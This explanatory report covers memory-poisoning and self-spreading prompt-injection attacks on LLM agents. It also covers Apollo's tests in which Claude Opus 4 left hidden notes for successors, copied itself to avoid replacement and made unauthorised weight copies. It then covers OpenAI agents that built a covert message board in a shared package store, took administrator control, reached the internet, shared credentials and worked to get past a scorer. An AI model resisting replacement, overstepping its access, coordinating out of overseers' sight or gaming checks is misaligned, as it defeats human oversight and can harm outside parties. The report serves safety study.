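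The researchers also tried 25 attacks on each of four public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false statement in 24 cases, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. The attacks had already worked in the laboratory, so these results show that the laboratory setup resembled the real products, but they are a poor guide to how often a new attack would succeed. The laboratory setup relied partly on leaked or reconstructed versions of the companies' hidden instructions.

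### Text that copies itself

Attackers can also plant text that includes instructions for the agent to pass it on. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Morris II, a 2024 test on email assistants in which researchers first demonstrated this. An assistant stored a hostile message, retrieved it while writing another email, and copied its instructions into the new email along with private information. The test used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron.

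In one configuration, about one in five emails written by assistants compromised another assistant. At that rate, the text would keep spreading only if each compromised assistant wrote to more than five vulnerable assistants on average (5 × 0.2 = 1). The test showed that such spread was feasible, but it ran in a controlled environment, not on a public email system.

*Prompt Infection* (2024) studied teams of agents that message one another directly. An attacker's text, copied from agent to agent, gave each one a job suited to its tools and collected data as it spread. According to *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), the text spread faster when all agents shared one message history than when each saw only some of the messages. Labelling each message with its source significantly reduced the spread when combined with other defences.

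By 2026, researchers had moved from studying attacks in messages to studying attacks in files. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes text that gets into an agent's AGENTS.md file and makes the agent send copies to others. In one version, the model has to write the outgoing message in its own words. The changing wording makes the text harder for a filter to recognise, but the instructions degrade from copy to copy, which limits how far they spread. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) shows that such text can spread through files between different agent products already in use, with no action by any user.

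### Tests on current agents

*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) also tested memory poisoning on agents that people use for work: Claude Code and OpenClaw, an autonomous assistant with persistent memory. On average, hostile text got into persistent memory in 66.9% of attempts on Claude Code and 73.7% of attempts on OpenClaw. A warning aimed at this attack made the agents much less likely to store hostile text, but gave little protection against instructions already in memory.

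*MemSecBench* (2026) tested 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. The malicious memory persisted in 84.2% of cases, and in 50.3% it affected a later task as the attacker intended. These figures are averages, and setups differ widely, partly because of the features that make memory useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found another agent, Hermes, considerably easier to poison than OpenClaw. Hermes has looser rules about what to save and automatically loads its saved memory into every new session, and both features help an agent with long projects.

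*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and reports the most relevant result for shared storage. Hostile text did more damage when it came from another agent or a tool than when it came from the user. Systems that kept the text as an intact record were the most vulnerable, while those that split it into separate facts diluted the attack.

Planted text can also multiply within one agent's memory. Yang and colleagues gave an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna multiple series of tasks, placing hostile text in one tool result during the first task of each series. They then tracked the text in five memory systems. When they tuned the text to each memory system, the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later task in 30% to 71% of the series.

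The agent's notes on those later tasks sometimes repeated the hostile instruction. With A-MEM, a system of linked notes, the agent retrieved hostile text in some later tasks, and in 63% of these, at least one retrieved entry had become contaminated after the original attack. Deleting the original entry would not have removed all the hostile text.

### Do real attackers have this much access?

Some of the earlier studies gave attackers more access than real ones have, by assuming that they could edit the memory directly. Dong and colleagues dropped that assumption, but their attack, MINJA, still needs a memory bank that all users share, and many personal assistants keep a separate memory for each user. Pulipaka and colleagues assume a much more realistic level of access, since their attacker only has to get the victim's assistant to read a document.

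The test conditions are a better reason for doubt. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated MINJA on a medical agent. When the agent's memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B. When it started with six correct records, two of them about the targeted patient, success fell to 6.67% and zero, respectively, probably because the agent retrieved correct examples alongside the false ones or in place of them. The experiment used two small, older models and one pair of patients, so the exact figures may not apply to other agents.

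Yang and colleagues found a similar effect with a newer model and much longer histories, filling the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations before the attack. The agent then followed the attacker's aim in 5.3% of later tasks with Memora, the worst-affected memory system, and in none with Letta. The tasks came in series averaging about 22 each, so even Memora's low rate per task meant that the attack succeeded at least once in 45% of its series.

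Outsiders can reach agents' memory without special access. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Manipulating AI memory for profit* reported that companies were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking one opens an assistant with a prompt already filled in, instructing it to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft studied public web pages and data from its Defender security software, and found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The count covers attempts, so it doesn't show how many assistants saved the instruction or changed their recommendations.

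Criminals have also targeted instruction files. On 22 May 2026, security researchers recorded the first activity of TrapDoor, a campaign that put malicious software into three public package collections used by programmers. The Hacker News (2026) reports more than 34 packages in over 384 versions, built to steal passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. According to Noqta (2026), the packages also planted altered CLAUDE.md files and similar files for the coding tool Cursor, which contained hidden instructions for the developer's agent. The attackers proposed malicious changes to well-known open-source AI projects too, including LangChain and OpenHands. The packages could steal data without an agent's help, so a theft alone would not show that an agent had obeyed the planted file.

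Attackers who can get their own software onto a victim's machine may have little need to poison an agent's memory. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 public skills for OpenClaw, judged 49 of them likely to be malicious. Most of the 49 exposed sensitive information, and the examples include skills that collect credit card details or login credentials. The audit also names one that poisons the agent's memory. False memories are more useful to attackers who can supply only text, such as the owner of a web page or the sender of an email.

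## Notes to future instances in a 2025 test of Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a document describing its tests of the model. The card included a summary from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Apollo had found an early version of the model "leaving hidden notes to future instances of itself" in an effort to undermine its developers' intentions. The same version had also forged legal documents and tried to write programs that copy themselves. Apollo thought none of these attempts was likely to work in practice.

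### A goal and a planned replacement

Apollo was looking for scheming, in which a model pursues a goal while hiding this from the people it works for. According to *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, 2025), a model can scheme only if it has a goal, is aware of its own situation, and can conclude that deception would serve the goal. Apollo usually wrote the goal into the prompt, so the model did not need to have acquired one in training.

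The details are in Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, which appeared on 19 June 2025. Apollo varied how hard it pushed the model:

- With a strong nudge, the prompt gave the model a goal, such as spreading renewable energy around the world, and told it to achieve this in the long term because "Nothing else matters."
- With no nudge, the prompt stated the goal without any emphasis.
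- With no goal, the prompt did not give the model anything to pursue. Apollo used this setting for only one task, in which a model could deliberately do badly on a test to avoid losing a skill.

The notes came from a scenario in which a company planned to replace the agent with a new model. In the part of one transcript that Apollo published, a fictional social media company was about to install a model designed to increase user engagement. The agent, which had the goal of keeping users safe, arranged for a copy of itself to take the new model's place and checked the file size to see whether this had worked. It then wrote a policy recommendation for the "new" model, which it described as "actually still me", and saved the recommendation on the server where that model would run.

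The agent needed a note because its goal existed only in the prompt, which a copy on another machine would not have. Apollo says the notes were meant to give the later version enough context to keep following the goal. A progress file in a software project solves the same problem, but in that case the developer wants the later agent to continue the work.

This example is milder than the phrase "hidden notes" suggests. The file had a descriptive name, was in the project folder and read like an ordinary memo favoring stricter moderation. It was subversive only because the company had chosen a different model and the agent had overridden that choice. Apollo does not consider the example worrying in itself, but cites it as a sign that models increasingly understand that they have no lasting memory by default but can leave information for a successor.

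### The released model did it too

Neither company reports how many runs contained a note. Apollo says only that both the early version of Opus 4 and the one Anthropic released left notes "very regularly". The published transcript comes from the released version, although the system card describes only the early one.

Apollo did publish comparisons of scheming in general, combined across seven tasks. With the strong nudge, the early and released versions did not differ significantly. Without it, the released model schemed about half as often as the early one, though still more than any of Anthropic's smaller Sonnet models that Apollo had tested. These rates cover every kind of scheming, so they cannot show whether notes became rarer.

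When Anthropic released Opus 4, it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. Based on similar scenarios of its own, it expected the model to behave roughly like other models already in use. Apollo's later comparison only partly supports this. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it a strange choice not to hire Apollo again for the final tests, given what Apollo had found in the early version.

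### What Apollo advised

Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy the early version, internally or publicly. The model deceived people at very high rates when deception was useful, and it schemed in almost every task even without the nudge. Its kinds of behavior were also more harmful than any that Apollo had seen in earlier models. Still, Apollo did not think the model was capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

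A month later, Apollo was unsure whether this advice had been too cautious. It had not known how Anthropic trained the model or what safeguards the company planned, and found it hard to predict behavior in real use from such simple scenarios. Apollo wrote that it should have recommended finding out where the scheming came from and doing more safety training before deployment.

Anthropic agreed that the results largely matched its own observations and called the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning. It attributed most of the behavior to the early version's excessive obedience to system prompts, the instructions a developer places at the start of a conversation. Anthropic had accidentally left the only dataset containing harmful system prompts out of the training. After it restored the data and made several other changes, the final model very rarely obeyed such prompts.

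That explanation doesn't fully account for the notes, because the released model still left them after Anthropic had largely fixed the obedience problem. One possible reason is that training a model to resist harmful prompts might not affect how it pursues goals that aren't harmful, such as spreading renewable energy or protecting users.

### Would a successor have followed the notes?

Neither Anthropic nor Apollo reports that a later instance read any of the notes, but OpenAI's agents in 2026 read and used one another's messages. In the published transcript, the "new model" was a file of about 84 megabytes, far too small to contain a large language model.

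Anthropic separately tested how Opus 4 responds to notes from a supposed predecessor. In a fictional scenario, the system prompt told the model that it had already escaped from Anthropic's servers, that a progress file described its earlier efforts and that it should continue. Opus 4 read the file and followed it without questioning whether it should. Anthropic considers this another case of excessive obedience, in which the model obeyed a past instance as it would a user. Ordinary training had done little to discourage this, and Anthropic added specific countermeasures only very late, so the behavior was still largely present in the released model.

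The test does not show how much the file influenced the model, because the system prompt had also ordered the model to continue. Xu and Wu's experiments with outdated instruction files isolated a file's influence more clearly, because only the file told the agents to depart from the existing code. The result did not alarm Anthropic, because models generally avoided starting an escape and the company believed its security would stop one.

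In another of Anthropic's scenarios, the model found evidence that its developers were about to retrain it for a clearly harmful purpose. It made what it believed was an unauthorised copy of its weights, then saved an explanation of the decision for future instances. Anthropic saw such copying in only a few cases and says this scenario stretches plausibility. The model explained its decision openly and signed the explanation, which fits Anthropic's wider finding that Opus 4 almost always described its extreme actions instead of hiding them.

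### A lasting tendency or an invitation?

These results could mean that Opus 4 tends to treat later instances as partners and will use them to protect a goal from its developers. The model left notes regularly, both versions did so, and the goals Apollo quotes from its prompts do not mention notes. In Anthropic's tests, the model would also continue work that a past instance had supposedly begun.

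The results could also mean that Opus 4 wrote the notes because they were the obvious next step in the story it was given. Apollo gave it a goal, often told it that nothing else mattered, and let it discover that it was about to be replaced. An agent that takes such a prompt literally has good reason to write to its successor even if it doesn't care about successors in any other setting. Anthropic notes that none of Apollo's tests used a typical prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and that some of the companies had names like "SocialMedia Co."

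Apollo concedes that its tests cannot easily separate what a model can do from what it is inclined to do. If one model schemes in 70% of runs and another in 30%, the first may be better at seeing that scheming would work, or it may be more willing to scheme. Apollo considers the results a clean measure of inclination only when the model is given no goal, and the task it used in that setting did not involve notes.

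Changing the scenario would help to tell the explanations apart:

| Change to the test | Expected if the model has a lasting tendency | Expected if the scenario invited the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Announce the replacement but give the agent no goal | Notes continue | Notes mostly stop |
| Provide an approved handover file | The agent still hides some notes elsewhere | The agent uses the approved file |
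| Replace the fictional company with realistic work | Notes stay as common or increase | Notes become rarer |

A single run tests only the instance that writes the note. To see whether a later instance finds the note and acts on it, a researcher would also have to start a second run with access to the note.

Every published example from 2025 has a strong cue in the prompt or the scenario, so the evidence fits a response to those cues better than a lasting aim of the model's own. This is only partly reassuring, because users do give agents ambitious goals and companies do replace models. If those two conditions are enough to produce a note, a model can undermine a developer's decision without having any lasting aim.

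Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) draws a similar distinction between pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behavior everywhere, and context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in some situations. The company considers undetected severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely. It argues that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low, but acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

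### What developers reported about later models

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it advertised that the model improved its work by using its own notes, according to Natural 20's *Mythos 5 just got released*. Memory saved in files also made the model better at the strategy game *Slay the Spire*. A model that writes useful notes for approved purposes can presumably write them for other purposes too.

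Anthropic's risk assessments began to cover what a model might leave for later models. In an April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined six main ways a model could contribute to serious harm. Two of them involve later models: planting weaknesses in code to help a future misaligned model, and corrupting the data used to train a future model.

An alignment audit can also miss a strategy that relies on stored text. AI Safety Turkey's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes a study in which researchers deliberately made a model misaligned. The model used memory outside its context to evade oversight, and the audit failed to detect it. Because the researchers induced the misalignment, the study doesn't show how often ordinary models behave this way.

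Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reports how well groups of agents search the web and write programs. Its safety tests give less attention to cooperation between agents, and its alignment assessment has no section on notes between instances. Anthropic asked another of its models, Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the assessment with internal discussions. Mythos 5 pointed out that the draft left out how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. Early measurements suggested that Opus 5 could pass on those agents' claims to users without checking them. Anthropic found the review broadly reasonable and said it would include such settings in future.

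Anthropic also monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5, which avoids the problem of invented companies. It found no evasion of oversight. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, the model tried to get around a safety filter or network restriction, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately, to finish the user's task. In September, Anthropic reported similar results for Mythos 5.1. It found no long-term strategic deception, but in very rare cases the model started helper agents with their permission checks turned off. Such monitoring is better evidence about everyday behavior than Apollo's scenarios, but few ordinary tasks give an agent a reason to protect a goal from its replacement.

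Experiments on groups of agents went further than the system cards. In August 2026, Anthropic described asking each of 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects, and giving them a shared forum to coordinate and review one another's findings. Its wider experiments with groups of Claude agents found coordination failures, collusion and sabotage. That month, Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concluded that current tests, except those in the Opus 5 card, fail to measure what agents can do together or are inclined to do. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that by November, Anthropic was also testing whether a model would publish harmful content to public package registries. Software in these registries can reach agents far outside the company that ran the model.

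Staging a scenario that a model takes as real has become harder. In 2025, Apollo Research found that models recognised a test and acted on this in fewer than 1% of cases, judging by their written reasoning. By then, Apollo had already corrected implausible dates and file sizes because models noticed them. In August 2025, it found that OpenAI's GPT-5 regularly reasoned about the purpose of its tests (Apollo Research, *Scheming research*).

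Anthropic now also looks for such awareness in a model's internal activity, which can reveal suspicions that the model never writes down. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test, and let this influence a substantive choice, in 43% of the transcripts from an automated behavioral audit. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior, or even in which direction. A repeat of Apollo's replacement scenario would need that estimate, because a model that suspects a test might leave a note to play along, or leave none to look safe.

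## The first notes in OpenAI's package store, May to July 2026

Claude Opus 4 wrote notes to a successor in a test scenario for which Apollo Research had invented a company and a planned replacement. A year later, OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another during training without any such scenario. In the first note, an agent asked for a missing file. Two weeks later, notes helped agents reach the internet. Agents kept adding notes until early July, when OpenAI rebuilt the server that held them.

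### One store for many sandboxes

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what an agent's code can affect. For some tasks, it gives an agent a tool for starting helper agents and exchanging messages with them. But in most settings, it wants agents to stay isolated from one another, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

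Agents that write or run programs often need packages, ready-made pieces of software that programmers normally download from public websites. OpenAI did not want the sandboxes to contact those websites directly, so it ran its own package store using JFrog's Artifactory software. The store fetched packages from the internet and passed them on. Many sandboxes had no other connection to the outside, so the store was one of the few things an agent could reach beyond its own sandbox.

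The agents had separate computers but used the same store. Wijk and colleagues, at the research groups METR and Redwood Research, note that Artifactory does not separate its users' activity, so agents could notice one another installing packages. OpenAI had also given the agents the same credentials for the store. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI says the agents used these credentials to build their message board and did not need to exploit any flaw. OpenAI also calls them "reader credentials" in the report, but they evidently let an agent save a file that others could open.

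The agents could therefore leave notes using the access OpenAI had given them for installing software, without breaking in. The agents in the Tampere experiment similarly used a scratch space that turned out to be shared.

### From a stray file to a message board

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the early dates from an OpenAI talk at the Black Hat security conference. On 7 May, OpenAI began training an experimental model. The next day, an agent received a spreadsheet to complete. The task referred to files on Google Drive, which the agent could not open without internet access. After reasoning for a long time, it tried to get online by breaking into the package store. It failed, but the attempt left a file in the store.

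That file was not a message, and OpenAI does not report that any other agent read it. OpenAI's list of events dates the first stray file earlier, to 20 April.

The first note came on 12 May, from an agent in another training run. The agent needed a protein database file that OpenAI's staff "accidentally forgot to upload", as the OpenAI researcher Eric Wallace put it in SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026). It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file and might see a note in the store, but ended the thought with "but likely no". It then saved the message "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

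On 13 May, another agent from the same training experiment needed the same file. This one had internet access and searched public sources for it. Meanwhile, other agents exploring the store began to find notes that asked for information or files. They added their own requests and exchanged messages, and over time the notes became a message board. OpenAI does not report whether anyone supplied the protein file.

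### Why an impossible task leads to the store

Both tasks were missing files they required, which OpenAI had not intended. It tries to repair faulty tasks, but some get through because its training runs are very large and the systems behind them are prone to small failures.

When a task is missing a necessary file, an agent can complete it only by finding the file somewhere else. The agent could also stop and report the problem, but OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up. In another training task, an agent had to publish a post on a test website and set its update time to a certain date and hour. The website had no setting for this, so the agent searched its whole environment until it found a way to take control of the machine and change the time.

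The clearest figures come from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board in July. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

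(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

These figures are consistent with what happened in May, though they describe the board that agents set up after the rebuild, and an unsolved task may be very hard rather than impossible. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to reason. An agent that solves its task early stops before it has much reason to look around, while one with an impossible task can keep searching until its budget runs out.

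### How a memory aid becomes an invitation

The agent that wrote on 12 May was trying to reach other agents, but many notes were not meant for other agents. OpenAI later reviewed the chains of thought from training (the reasoning text a model writes before it acts) and found rare cases in which agents without a messaging tool had started to collaborate. Often, one agent had saved a note in a shared system as a memory aid or to test what the system would accept. Another agent found the note, concluded that it was not alone and began to use the same place for messages.

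A package store should contain only packages, so an agent that finds a note there learns that another agent was able to write to the store and that the text has survived, even if the note's content is useless. The agents that found notes on 13 May could therefore see that messages got through, which the agent on 12 May could only guess.

OpenAI illustrates the pattern with an invented note: "agent-07: answer(Q12)=42; need answer(Q19)=?" The first half could be an agent's private record of a result, but in the second half the agent asks for something in return, which gives a reader who knows the answer to question 19 a reason to reply. Each reply makes the place easier to notice and more useful to visit. OpenAI thinks the agents' readiness to collaborate came from training with its official messaging tool.

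### What the notes made possible

By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the store to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board. It is unclear how much the notes helped at that point. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026), a report on the conference talk, says the agents posted their technique for others to reuse, but in OpenAI's list of events, the first evidence of agents explicitly sharing the technique on the board is from 26 June.

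Wallace told the conference that once one model gets through a door, it can "leave the door open for other agents". Agents running different models and taking different tests could all use the board, according to SC Media. When OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model on 11 June, it could read the messages earlier models had left. On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the store, and over the next week they used the board to share commands, results and credentials.

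Wijk and colleagues reviewed one transcript from before the rebuild. It came from the agent that OpenAI believes was the first to gain administrator control. That agent had also found the board, and reasoned that agents with different tasks were trying to help one another. Almost everything else known about the first board comes from OpenAI.

### Warnings that did not stop the runs

In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and also noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not report what the team did about this. Cybersecurity Dive (2026), reporting on the Black Hat talk, wrote that the models had exchanged information for months without employees knowing. OpenAI's technical report corrected that three weeks later.

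A second warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI does not explain why. The alert may have seemed less serious because a test of hacking skills produces activity that looks like hacking.

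Stopping that run would have stopped its agents but left their notes in the store, where any later agent with the shared credentials could read them. To end the exchange, someone would also have had to clear the notes and prevent agents from writing new ones.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats both episodes as missed chances to prevent the July attack on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI largely agrees. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while in its summary, published the same day, it wrote that they "should have".

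In September, an outside researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found a further sign. OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May, according to *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters article in Claims Journal. Wiedermann-Moeller argues that catching this at the time could have prevented the July attack. OpenAI replied that its report had already disclosed the events of that day. Neither side found evidence that the probing was part of the attack, so catching it would have helped mainly by prompting OpenAI to watch its agents more closely.

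Two employees had emailed executives about that broader concern months before the attack. They worried that OpenAI was not adequately monitoring its newest models during testing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that the executives answered that testing had to proceed as fast as possible to release the models on time.

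### The outage and the rebuild

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the store made it unavailable. After an alert on 5 July, incident responders found signs that an intruder had administrator control. Later that day, OpenAI took the store offline, preserved its contents for investigation and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt store went online early on 6 July. OpenAI stopped giving the shared credentials to new research runs and blocked the flaw that had let agents take control. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

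The new store started empty, so agents could no longer read the old notes. OpenAI calls this loss a side effect of the rebuild, but several early accounts suggested it was the purpose. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* that the company had discovered the messages and shut the operation down. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly slows research after its own models secretly coordinated hacks* lists deleting the message board among OpenAI's repairs.

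The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the board or grasp the significance of the agents' communication. Other staff had known about the board since late May, and the responders on 27 June had described it correctly, but the leaders treated the July outage as a break-in at one server and fixed the flaw they had found. Because they did not know about the notes, they had no reason to check whether agents could leave text in the new store by some other means. Agents found a way to do so on 8 July.

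### Separate runs that found each other

Some press accounts also got the origin of the group wrong. Forlini wrote that the model "spun out multiple iterations of itself", which then began to work together. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) describes one model that got stuck on a cybersecurity test, discovered that it could write to the store and left a note about this. Both articles appeared on 6 August, before OpenAI's technical report.

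According to the technical report, the stray file of 8 May and the note of 12 May came from agents in two different training runs. Nothing in the report suggests that the second agent knew about the first. OpenAI had started the runs, and no agent had launched the others. The agents learned of one another from what they found in the store.

No single agent's transcript contained a plan for the whole group, because the group formed one note at a time. OpenAI had also already left communication between agents switched off in many of these training environments. If one model had sent out helpers instead, OpenAI could have looked for the plan in that model's transcript and tried to prevent a repeat by switching off the tool that starts helpers. In this case, a reviewer who opened one transcript would see an agent reading and writing files, and perhaps remarking on the others. To find out how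 many agents were involved and what they had told each other, the reviewer would have to examine the store itself.

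## The rebuilt message board and the handover to a successor, July 2026

When OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, the rebuilt package store held none of the notes from May and June. By the end of 8 July, agents had started a new message board there. About 1,200 agents used it over the next five days and left more than 70,000 messages and files. This board is much better documented than the first, because Wijk and colleagues obtained a copy of its contents and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs.

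### Folder names as messages

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, where each had to use one specified flaw to retrieve its hidden text. The agents had different budgets, and many ran for several days.

ExploitGym's developers estimate that in 30% to 40% of the programs, the specified flaw cannot lead to the hidden text, which makes the task unsolvable. This helps explain why 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.

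One agent's task involved a flaw whose output the program discarded. While looking for another way in, the agent found that it could create folders in a part of the package store that other agents could see. OpenAI had stopped giving agents the old shared credentials, but creating a folder required only the minimal access agents need to install packages. At first, the agent made folders only to test what the store would accept. Seven hours later, it had concluded that its task was impossible and had noticed other agents using the store. It realised that a folder's name could carry a message.

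At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, the agent created a folder named "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". "No consumer" meant nothing in the program used the flaw's output. The agent later called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task.

OpenAI's timeline dates the first message on the new board to 16:01 UTC, seven hours earlier than Wijk and colleagues do. The two accounts agree if OpenAI counted the agent's first test folder and Wijk and colleagues counted its first request for help. Other agents had already begun exchanging messages through a different part of the store that afternoon. PHASEONE10841 didn't know about their board, which never attracted as many users.

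The request for help would puzzle most human readers, but other agents often understood such messages at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents were instances of the same or similar models, working on the same or similar tasks. The "zz" at the start also helped, because the tool that agents used to list folders sorted names in reverse alphabetical order and so put those beginning with "zz" first.

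Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. One newcomer reacted with "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". PHASEONE10841 apparently did not realise that it had started the messaging, and thought that many agents had discovered it at the same time.

Wijk and colleagues sorted the contents by their wording:

| Type of content, 7 to 13 July | Number |
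|---|---|
| Information and ideas, including replies | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as claims on a task | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |

The total is about 75,000 items, or roughly 63 per agent. In half of them, agents passed on information or answered someone, and in a quarter they asked for something. The counts are approximate, partly because a folder name holds little text, so agents had to split each file across hundreds or thousands of folders. Another 75,000 entries fit no category and are probably mostly stray pieces of files.

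### A predecessor's notes

Within four hours of starting the board, agents had found a way to work out the correct answer to any ExploitGym task without using the specified flaw, according to Wijk and colleagues. But they had read the paper that describes the test, and concluded that an automatic scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. They called an agent that had already seen its answer this way "poisoned". Much of their work over the next four days was an attempt to get past the transcript check, but OpenAI's version of the test did not have one, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

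On the morning of 9 July, about ten hours after the first message, an agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger remaining budget found the board. It took a similar name, told PHASEONE10841 that their tasks were identical, and asked for its full notes, promising to give credit and collaborate. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the newcomer "can take over research". It posted a compressed file of its findings and projects, and warned that the scorer was strict about how an agent had obtained its answer.

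The newcomer read the file and thanked its author. In its reasoning, as paraphrased by Wijk and colleagues, it called PHASEONE10841 "my predecessor" and noted that it did not need to inspect a certain piece of source code because the predecessor had already done so. Wijk and colleagues explain that OpenAI let them publish only 30 passages of reasoning verbatim, so they had to paraphrase others. They also describe the newcomer as the first agent's designated successor.

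The file worked like a progress file in a software project, and the successor accepted its conclusions without repeating the checks behind them. This saved effort where the conclusions were right. But the warning about the scorer was wrong, and the successor organised most of its later work around that warning. The successor might have reached the same conclusion alone, since other agents had drawn it from the published paper.

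The successor had a larger budget than its predecessor, so it could do more than continue the research. It reasoned that it should "not own everything" and began to assign work to other agents. It had given out 31 assignments by early afternoon on 9 July, and it eventually sent hundreds. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 20% of all assignments on the board that day and about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the successor. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

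The predecessor was still running and trying out other agents' discoveries that afternoon, so it had handed over its work before its last moments. That morning it had also made a request that mattered more than its file, asking whether anyone had credentials for Hugging Face, where it had seen a restricted dataset that might help. About a day later, another agent took up the search, found working credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board.

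Some agents used the board as their own memory. Occasionally, a sandbox reset returned an agent to an earlier state and erased its recent memory, but left its messages on the board. Agents began saving backups of their notes there. After a reset, one agent found messages under its own name that it did not remember sending.

On 19 July, agents running another unreleased OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator control of it. OpenAI says this model belongs to the same family as its next model, Astra. Anyone with access to that part of the store could read the files, so the agents did not need a message addressed to them.

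### Replies and mailboxes

No one had designed the board, so agents had to work out how to address one another. They gave themselves names, usually based on their tasks, and addressed messages with "TO" and the recipient's name. Many added a label for the reply, which the sender could search for. Wijk and colleagues counted 24,778 messages in a standard reply format that named a sender or recipient, and think their strict counting rule missed many more.

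By the evening of 9 July, the list of folders had grown too long to read easily. One agent created a folder to serve as its mailbox and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. It told others to put their messages inside its folder, then tried to reply to another agent with the same task. That agent had no mailbox yet, so the reply had to go in the main list as before.

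The other agent wrote to the new mailbox about five hours later and eventually made its own. Some hours after that, another agent looked inside someone's mailbox. In the investigators' paraphrase, it reasoned that it would use this "new convention" because a mailbox would be shorter to read than the main list. It then made a mailbox, which eventually collected 124 entries. This is the earliest case the investigators found of an agent clearly copying the idea rather than possibly reinventing it. By the end of 13 July, agents had posted 19,504 messages in mailboxes.

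The mailbox spread because agents could see one working. A newcomer only had to notice how others had named their folders, and did not need to read any instructions. The first mailbox had also been announced, but it held no messages to show that anyone used it.

### Holds, vetoes and signatures

To avoid spoiling one another's work, agents also began to mark shared files with an "owner", post "HOLD" when others should wait, and invite a "VETO" before doing something risky. In one team, the owner of a shared file stopped answering and the file disappeared. Another member had a copy but hesitated to replace the file, because only the owner was supposed to write it. It looked up how the team had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown, received no veto and uploaded its copy. When the owner came back, it thanked its teammate and agreed to leave the file alone.

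Agents did not always follow these rules in a useful way. One proposed a riskier action and gave the others about 40 seconds to object, which was too little time for anyone to respond. It then treated their silence as permission. OpenAI quotes a complaint about an agent whose programs kept blocking a shared queue after others had repeatedly asked it to pause.

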